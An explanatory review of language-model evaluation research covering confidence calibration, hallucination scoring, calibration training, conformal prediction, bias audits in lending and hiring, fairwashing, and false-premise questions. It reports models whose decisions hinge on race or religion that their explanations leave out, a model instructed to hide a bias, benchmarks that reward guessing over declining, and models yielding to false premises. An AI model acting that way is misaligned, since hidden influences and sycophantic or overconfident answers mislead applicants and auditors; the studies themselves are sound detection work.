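*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On school science and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

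Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. It gives a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at which the person died and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within 1 year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of being within 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%.

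People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The overall gap of 9 percentage points therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. A harder set would have made the same models look more overconfident.

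The five reasoning models were much better at LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models:

| | Average confidence | True probability | ECE | Correlation of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, averaged 80% confidence but was right only 53% of the time, and its confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the question. One weakness of the study is that it dropped every question for which any model gave an unusable reply, which left only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. The unusable replies included 54 in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

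### Knowing more and declining less

Those tests required an answer to every question, but a user might prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall that lets models decline to answer. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining leaves the score unchanged. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions the model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

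*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three models scored above zero when the test was new. GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, the most of any model. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. It therefore got about half of all the questions wrong.

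Scores rose quickly in 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40, seven points above the previous leader. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 recalled more facts than any other model tested but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis later recorded that Fable 5 got 65% of the questions right. With a net score of 40, it must have got about 25% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 10%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 70% of the questions it didn't get right.

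The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% right and a net score of 67. By the same arithmetic, it got about 12% wrong, which is a little under 60% of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate.

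A newer version of a model can decline less often than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower. If it did about as well as Mythos 5 on the questions Mythos 5 answered, slightly less than half of its extra answers were right.

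Good calibration on facts may not extend to matters of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". In a biology exercise, it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Such questions have no answer key, so the usual scores can't measure calibration on them.

### How training makes models overconfident

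Post-training seems to cause much of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on a standard multiple-choice test, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised the ECE by 0.13. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 0.03. The combined effect varied greatly by model, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

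Earlier research gives two explanations. Reward models tend to score confident replies higher, and training on people's preferences can concentrate probability on the preferred answer, leaving less for others that might be correct. But these effects can't be inevitable, since the reasoning models in LifeEval had also gone through post-training and were well calibrated on average.

Models also state higher confidence in an answer that appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four options given as the answer, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's. They then asked how likely the answer was to be right. When the answer was in the model's turn, written percentages were 18 points higher on average, and confidence expressed in words, converted to numbers, was 27 points higher. The researchers tested all four options,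 including ones the model would not have chosen, so the effect depends on whose turn the answer appears in, not on who wrote it.

A third cause is that a model's stated confidence may not use all the information in its activations, as Sarfati and colleagues' results with probes suggest. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models store the confidence they will state separately from the internal signal of whether they are right. Models may also partly imitate the way people report confidence. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the chat models' stated confidence figures were multiples of five. In the three models for which they compared stated confidence with token probabilities, fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were multiples of five.

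### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give nothing for "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining scores 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p-c(1-p)$$

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*):

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
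|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Most tests use the scoring in the first row, where a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so guessing always raises a model's expected score. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It can expect 72 points if it guesses, but gets 60 if it says it doesn't know the other 40. So a developer who wants to top the rankings will choose the version that guesses. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score from guessing falls to 72 − 3 × 28 = −12, while the honest version still gets 60.

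Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can decide when to decline. This can reward a model for using its confidence well, but it doesn't make the confidence accurate. For example, the chatbot that gave 60 answers at 90% confidence got 45 of them right. With a penalty of 3 points, its stated confidence would imply a score of 54 − 3 × 6 = 36 on those answers. Its actual score would be 45 − 3 × 15 = 0, the same as if it had declined them all.

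The right penalty also depends on the use. Someone who wants ideas to check later may accept answers the model is only 30% confident in, whereas a lender that sends answers straight to applicants might want 90%. No single cut-off suits both, but well-calibrated confidence figures would let each choose their own.

### Rescaling confidence afterwards

*Temperature scaling* corrects confidence without retraining the model. A neural network gives each option a raw score *z*, which the software turns into a probability. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number *T*:

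$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the *T* that works best on a set of questions with known answers. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which reduces overconfidence. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

With two options, *T* = 2 lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%, which is how often the chatbot's 90% answers were right. It also lowers 60% to 55%, although the answers at 60% were already well calibrated. The ECE still falls from 0.09 to 0.02. The AUROC stays at 0.58 because the ranking of answers by confidence doesn't change, so the user is no better at telling which ones are wrong.

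A single *T* also can't correct the hard-easy effect. On LifeEval, the models' confidence was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The same formula could be applied to a written percentage by treating it as a choice between "right" and "wrong", but a *T* above 1 would then pull every figure towards 50%. It would raise the average of 34% on the hardest questions, where the true figure was about 10%, and lower the average of 80% on the easiest, where the true figure was 92%.

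Temperature scaling takes little compute and is useful when new questions resemble the ones used to choose *T*. Otherwise the correction may be too strong or too weak. The usual form also needs the model's raw scores or token probabilities, which most companies don't provide.

### Changing the prompt

Users who can't see token probabilities can still change how they ask for a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest first copying the model's answer into the user's turn. In their test, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.18 on average for confidence given as percentages and by 0.26 for confidence given in words. The method takes almost no effort and requires no training.

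These figures probably overstate what a user would gain. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Almost anything that lowered confidence would therefore have improved the ECE. If a model is right 80% of the time and states 85%, lowering its confidence by 18 points would make its calibration worse. A lender should test the method on its own questions before relying on it.

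Asking a model for its confidence several times and averaging the answers doesn't necessarily improve calibration. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this with three small models, asking each three times. It lowered each model's average ECE across five datasets by about 0.02 at most, though ECE fell much more on some datasets and rose on others. Michael and colleagues suggest asking models to consider why they might be wrong, since this reduces overconfidence in people, but they did not test this in their study.

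### Fine-tuning on the Brier score

Li and colleagues had more success when they trained models to state better figures. The Brier score rewards honest confidence, but it applies to a number, and a language model produces a probability for each token it could write. Their method, ConfTuner, takes the probability *q<sub>i</sub>* that the model would write each percentage *i* from 0 to 100, and calculates the average Brier score it would get:

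$$\ell(\mathbf{q},y)=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "20". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.579. Training reduces this loss by making "20" more likely and "90" less likely.

Training with this loss doesn't require labels giving the correct confidence for each question. Li and colleagues prove that the loss, like the ordinary Brier score, is lowest when the model always writes the percentage closest to the true probability.

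They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They then tested them on new HotpotQA questions and on four other datasets, which covered trivia, school mathematics, common misconceptions and questions with unstated reasoning steps:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on the four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
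| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

Much of the improvement was lost on new kinds of question. For Llama, training removed about 92% of the calibration error on HotpotQA and 45% on the other datasets. Results also varied by dataset. Llama's expected calibration error on trivia fell from 0.19 to 0.04, but Qwen's on school mathematics stayed at 0.13.

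After training on percentages, the models were also better than the untrained models at separating right answers from wrong ones with "high", "medium" and "low", so they had learned something more general than which numbers to write. But a proof about the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, and Qwen's ECE of 0.42 on familiar questions shows that training can fall far short.

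### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for false confidence

Damani and colleagues (2026) added the Brier score to the reward in reinforcement learning, so that a model learns to answer correctly and to state its confidence at the same time. Their method is called RLCR. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. The first term is necessary because a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0%. For an answer with probability *p* of being right and stated confidence *c*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². This is highest when the model states a confidence of *p*, and that maximum rises with *p*.

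Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics in this way. They tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | Brier, mathematics | ECE, other questions | Brier, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
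| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Rewarding only right answers did little for calibration on mathematics and made it worse on other questions. RLCR more than halved the ECE on mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59% to 65%, but cut it by only a third on the other questions. The model's Brier score on those was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 44%, its average accuracy, every time. That figure was not available in advance, however. Those questions were also harder for the model, so the hard-easy effect may explain some of the difference.

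Even within mathematics, RLCR did not teach the model to adjust its confidence enough. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one difficult set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's habits before reinforcement learning, when it rarely stated less than 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually writes, and the model seldom tried a low figure. The effect of training on each possible figure *i* is

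$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i(u_i-J)$$

Here *η<sub>i</sub>* is the model's raw score for that figure, *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of writing it, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the average reward for writing it, and *J* is the average reward overall. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes either "95" or "30" as its confidence. The average reward for "30" is 0.42 higher. If the model writes "30" one time in five, training pushes it towards "30" with a strength of 0.068. If it writes "30" one time in a thousand, the strength is 0.0004, about 160 times weaker.

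Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to state a wide range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model got a question right 30 times out of 50, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. Averaged over all 50 answers, the targets equal the success rate of 60%. The researchers then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0% or 100%. They train it on the reasoning only when the answer is right, to avoid teaching it to reproduce its mistakes.

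Adding CalibSFT cut RLCR's ECE by about 40% on both kinds of question. It also improved the average calibration of four other reinforcement learning methods. Used alone, it reduced the ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's average confidence became more realistic, but its confidence was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how much a leading model would gain. They also required automatic marking, which is available for mathematics but not for most advice.

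### Conformal prediction: a set of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* gives the user a set of possible answers instead of a corrected percentage. The software chooses the set so that it will contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, one version works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, and record the probability the model gives to the right option for each.
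2. Arrange these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For a new question, include every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives "seven years" 0.60, "six years" 0.25, "ten years" 0.10 and "five years" 0.05, the user sees "seven years or six years". In general, with *n* known questions and a permitted error rate of α, the software takes the probability in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

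$$\Pr(\text{right answer is in the set})\geq 1-\alpha$$

This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, because a poor model gets larger sets. It requires only that the new question be *exchangeable* with the known ones, meaning that all 100 were equally likely to come in any order. Drawing them all at random from the same source meets this condition.

The guarantee holds on average, over all the sets of 99 questions a developer could have drawn and over new questions. With one particular set, the true rate could easily be 87% or 93%. Using more questions would reduce this variation.

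The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each type of question. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's questions are about US credit rules and 20% are about UK ones. If its answer sets contain the right answer 95% of the time for US questions and 70% for UK questions, the overall rate is 90%. That meets a 90% guarantee, even though the rate for UK users is well below it. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups in advance and have enough questions from each.

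The 90% guarantee applies across all questions, so when the software gives a single answer, that answer may be right less often. Suppose that, out of 1,000 four-option questions, the software gives one option for 600 and all four for the other 400. The sets of four always contain the right answer, so all 100 errors the guarantee allows could be among the 600 single answers. Those would then be right only 83% of the time, though users are most likely to trust them.

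Free-text answers are harder still, because the software can't list every possible answer and usually has to choose from answers the model has generated. If none of them is right, no cut-off can put the right answer in the set.

Like the other methods, conformal prediction is least reliable when the questions differ from those used for calibration. If a lender calibrates its chatbot on general trivia and applicants ask about a new credit law, the two kinds of question are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies. The lender would need to calibrate the chatbot on a random sample of applicants' questions, have staff establish the right answers, and repeat this as the questions or the law change.

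## Finding bias in recommendations

A model can be well calibrated and still reject some loan applicants because of their religion. A lender could check for this by reading the model's explanations, or by changing the religion in an applicant's file and seeing whether the decision changes. The second method is much more reliable, because a reader can find only the influences that the explanations mention.

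### Comparing pairs of decisions

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them matching résumés under different names. The same method works on models. Suppose the lender makes two versions of 1,000 loan files, which differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religion:

| | Majority-religion version approved | Majority-religion version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority-religion version approved** | 520 | 65 |
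| **Minority-religion version refused** | 35 | 380 |

The model approves 585 of the minority versions and 555 of the majority versions, a difference of 3 percentage points. In 900 files the decision stayed the same. If religion had no effect, the other 100 should split about evenly between the two kinds of flip. *McNemar's test* measures how uneven the split is:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|65-35|-1)^2}{100}=8.41$$

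Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction. Chance alone would produce a value this high about 4 times in 1,000, which is good evidence if religion is the only influence the lender tested. But if the lender tested 90 influences that had no effect, 4 or 5 would pass the usual 5% standard by chance. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the standard to 0.056%, which the religion result doesn't meet. If 2,000 files gave the same proportions, the value would be 17.4, which would easily pass the stricter standard.

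Gao, Jiang and Yan ran such a test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), using real job postings and invented applicants. In 24,024 pairs of applicants, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose only the one with a White-associated name 953 times and only the one with a Black-associated name 443 times, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-associated names. Seven significantly favoured Black-associated names, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, even after correction for the number of models. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex. The models answered only "yes" or "no", without explanations.

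### Searching for influences the model leaves out

An auditor who tests for race has to suspect race first. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for suspects:

1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes facts that might sway a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. A second model writes paired versions of each input, one that emphasises the fact and one that removes or reverses it. A third model discards influences whose paired versions differ in other ways too.
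3. The software drops any influence that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 inputs, and then on larger and larger samples. The software applies McNemar's test, corrected for the number of influences, and gives up early on those unlikely to pass.
5. Another model reads the reasoning wherever a decision flipped. If more than 30% of these cases cite the influence, the software drops it.

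Any influence that passes all five steps counts as an unmentioned bias. To test the procedure, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise applicants for various attributes and to hide the bias. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It also correctly excluded all 40 cases in which they had told the model to state its bias openly.

They then tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba. The models screened 1,336 résumés for a software job at Meta, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

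### What the search found

In hiring, 22 of the 23 unmentioned biases favoured women or people with Black-associated names, and the other was QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers. Many of the 22 are the same bias tested in different ways, such as by changing pronouns or first names. Most effects were between 3 and 5 points. Biases about sex and race in loans and admissions went in the same directions.

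Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed its decision. It approved ethnic minority applicants 6.0 points more often, and cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the cases where changing ethnicity changed the decision. When an application described a janitor with an income of $156,564 as Caucasian, Claude called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected him, citing possible fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared, as with the gender-swapped traffic dilemma.

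The 12.4% probably overstates how much Claude left out. Some decisions flip by chance, and a faithful explanation of those would not cite religion. The published test result implies that about 350 decisions flipped, with about 90 more in one direction than in the other. Religion may therefore have caused only about a quarter of the flips, and even completely faithful explanations might have cited it no more often than that. The result for ethnicity is stronger because, by the same calculation, ethnicity caused at least 60% of about 150 flips, and Claude almost never cited it.

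Many things can influence a model even when its list of unmentioned biases is short. Of the 90 possible influences on Claude's hiring decisions, the procedure dropped 65 because Claude cited them too often. Another 19 had no significant effect, which left 6. In a follow-up hiring test, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, far more than any unmentioned bias did, but the procedure excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of cases.

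The procedure also counts a factor as mentioned when the model denies that it mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. The procedure would then stop treating background as a possible unmentioned bias, even if it had swayed the decision. The procedure found no unmentioned biases in Grok's admissions decisions, but this is weak evidence that Grok treated applicants equally.

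### Larger effects in realistic prompts

The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate, and the gaps by race and sex were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared even with the instructions against bias still in place, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

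When the prompt included Meta's description and asked for only "yes" or "no", GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. So employers can't rely on an audit that used a simpler prompt than they do.

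Claude Sonnet 4's decision flipped on 63 résumés when researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning did not mention either as a factor in any of these cases. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same résumés and found smaller effects, which they attribute partly to having models reason before deciding.

Post-training may be one source of these preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Comparing ten pairs of models with and without post-training showed that it increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and the disability penalty about two and a half times.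 The models without post-training barely responded to qualifications either, so part of the increase may come from post-trained models responding more strongly to everything in the file.

### Biased answers after reasonable reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning helps somewhat in finding bias. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked five small models questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. For example, a question of this type might describe two people of different races visiting a restaurant that then blows up, and ask who caused the explosion. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

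For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was about 0.30 to 0.56. It was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. The correlation is moderate, so someone who read only the reasoning would catch some biased answers and miss many others. The true correlation may be stronger, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including those that went against the stereotype.

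Checking whether the reasoning is logical is not enough to find bias either. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, used classifiers to label about 27,000 reasoning traces on similar questions about gender. Logically coherent reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before correct ones. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably make them fairer. On one test, it raised the share of questions on which Llama 3 8B correctly said the answer was unknown from 43% to 76%, but on another it lowered QwQ's share from 85% to 68%.

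### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Even if a lender removes race and sex from every file, a model can still treat people differently by race or sex, because other facts can act as *proxies*, meaning that they are correlated with the deleted ones. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White.

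A paired test can also miss bias that works through a proxy. Suppose the lender's model never receives race but refuses everyone from one postcode, where 80% of its Black applicants and 20% of its White applicants live. Changing an applicant's race never alters the decision, yet the model refuses 80% of Black applicants and 20% of White ones.

The lender could find this problem by comparing refusal rates between the groups. For this it needs a record of applicants' race, or a good estimate of it, even if the model never uses race. The groups might also differ in income or debt, so the lender would still have to find the cause. Changing only the postcode in each file would expose the rule.

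Proxies also complicate the search for unmentioned biases. If a model cites membership of a cultural club that mostly attracts one ethnic group, it has partly disclosed the influence of ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their check for mentions doesn't catch such partial disclosures.

### Removing race from the activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and sex inside the model. They recorded its activations on pairs of texts about people of different races, averaged them for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

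$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint. If the two groups' average positions are 2 and 6, every activation moves to 4 along *u* and otherwise stays the same.

In four open-weight models, the method usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Like a probe, the method requires access to the model's activations.

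Some demographic differences inside a model have no visible effect on its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, August 2026) studied three small models. It identified a direction for expertise in the models' activations by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from beginners. When users stated their race, sex or income level in work-related questions, the activations often shifted along this direction. The reading level of the replies changed with income but hardly with race or sex. In a hiring task, the activations again varied by group along the expertise direction, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

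Fuentes and Mueller argue that tests of behaviour can therefore miss hidden biases. They also showed that this direction can affect decisions: pushing activations along it raised Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 25%. But such a push may be much larger than the differences between groups, and Llama 3 8B often gave rejected candidates higher expertise scores than accepted ones. A difference between groups along this direction isn't evidence that the model has treated anyone unfairly, but it is a reason to test the model with more prompts, since a bias absent from one prompt can appear in another.

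### Choosing an explanation that looks fair

A dishonest lender wouldn't need to change its model to hide a bias. Unlike the rigged models that fooled LIME and SHAP, an unfair model can stay exactly as it is while the lender picks a flattering explanation of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, demonstrated this with rule lists, which are short series of if-then rules that imitate a model's decisions. Their software searches for a list with a low value of

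$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda\times\text{length}$$

Disagreement is the share of decisions on which the list differs from the model. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Raising β gives more weight to how fair the list looks and less to how closely it matches the model.

One test used a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. The model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The rule list chosen to explain the model agreed with it on 90.8% of people, but the rule list's gap was only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important input to the model and the least important input to the rule list.

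A rule list meant to explain a model can match 90% of its decisions and still miss all of its unfairness. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 men and 37 of 100 women. A rule list that copies every decision, except that it approves 13 more women, agrees with the model 93.5% of the time but shows no gap in approval rates.

Explanations for individuals were even easier to manipulate. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, the software found a rule list that gave her the same prediction and treated men and women with similar records equally. The software did less well on a model that predicted reoffending. The list chosen for the whole group matched only 74.8% of that model's predictions, so a regulator who checked how often they matched would have had good reason to doubt the list.

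Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), that such explanations also worked for people outside the original group, which makes them harder to detect. The researchers suggest calculating how much unfairness can vary among explanations that closely match the model. If the range is wide, a fair-looking explanation is little evidence that the model is fair. As with the rigged models, an audit of the actual decisions would still reveal the gap.

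### When an influence is unfair

Arcuschin and colleagues describe each influence they detect as a candidate for further audit, not as a finding of discrimination, partly because a paired test may change more than it seems to. For example, a line about fluent Spanish could signal a language skill or an ethnic background. They tried other languages on four models, with 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests ethnicity played a part, though the samples were small.

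Even a clear result doesn't establish whether the influence is fair. Three of the models approved loans more often when the application was in flawless English. A lender could defend this only with evidence that grammar predicts repayment. Wang and colleagues note that their hiring results could reflect either accurate inferences about groups or harmful bias. A US lender could not justify using religion even if its inferences were accurate, because credit law forbids discrimination on that basis.

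Equal treatment can also be the wrong standard. US disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, so a model could make the same decision on both versions of every file and still be unfair to disabled applicants. For example, it might reject everyone with a gap in employment, including people who were out of work for medical treatment.

The direction of a bias in one system also doesn't reliably predict its direction in another. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Most of the recent language models in these audits favoured Black applicants and women, but that is weak evidence in Workday's defence because the claims concern its own software's decisions.

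## False premises and missing information in the question

Even a chatbot with no unfair bias can mislead an applicant if her question is faulty. She may assume something untrue, leave out a fact the answer depends on, or combine words in a way that makes no sense.

| Fault | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Why did the credit bureau turn down my loan? | The lender made that decision, so ask it for its reasons. The bureau can correct mistakes in your payment record. |
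| Missing fact | How long does a missed payment stay on my credit report? | Generally seven years in the United States and six in the United Kingdom. Where do you live? |
| Nonsense | How much torque should I apply to my debt-to-income ratio before I reapply? | Torque has nothing to do with debt. Do you want to know how far to lower the ratio? |

A good response corrects the mistake and then helps with what the user probably wanted to know. Telling the applicant that bureaus don't decide on loans would be accurate, but she still wouldn't know whom to write to. A nonsensical question is harder to repair than one with a false premise, because no correct figure for torque exists and the chatbot has to guess what she meant.

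### One false claim in five wordings

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether reasoning before answering helps models challenge false premises. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five requests that assumed the claim more and more strongly. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile. Here are shortened versions of the five requests, with the share of all false claims that two of the models rejected when reasoning was on:

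| Wording | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Is the Sphinx east of the Nile? | 84% | 79% |
| Tentative belief | I've heard that it is. Can you tell me more? | 79% | 69% |
| Firm belief | Everyone accepts that it is. What else supports this? | 76% | 63% |
| Request for an article | I have good sources for this. Could you write an article confirming it? | 70% | 50% |
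| Demand for a report | Write a report confirming it. | 59% | 30% |

Across six models, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. But even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a report.

The averages combine two problems. When the researchers asked neutrally, the models failed to reject 15% to 21% of false claims. The question didn't push them to agree, so they probably lacked the relevant knowledge. The wording caused a further drop in the rejection rate, which fell by 25 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for GPT-OSS-20B when the researchers demanded a report instead of asking neutrally.

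Insistent wording also made the models agree more with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro supported 80% of them when asked neutrally and 91% when told to write a report. Because of this gain, its accuracy on all claims fell only from 81% to 74%, which hides much of the effect on false ones.

Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most when the user was most insistent, adding about 13 points to its rejection rate for demands but only 1 point for neutral questions. But it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate from 74% to 68% when users asked for an article. Models that reasoned also took sides more often. The right response to partly true claims was to neither support nor reject them, and the models did so only 4% to 18% of the time.

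Language models wrote most of the requests, so real users might phrase them differently. GPT-OSS-20B judged the responses and was also one of the models tested, but its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on 397 responses.

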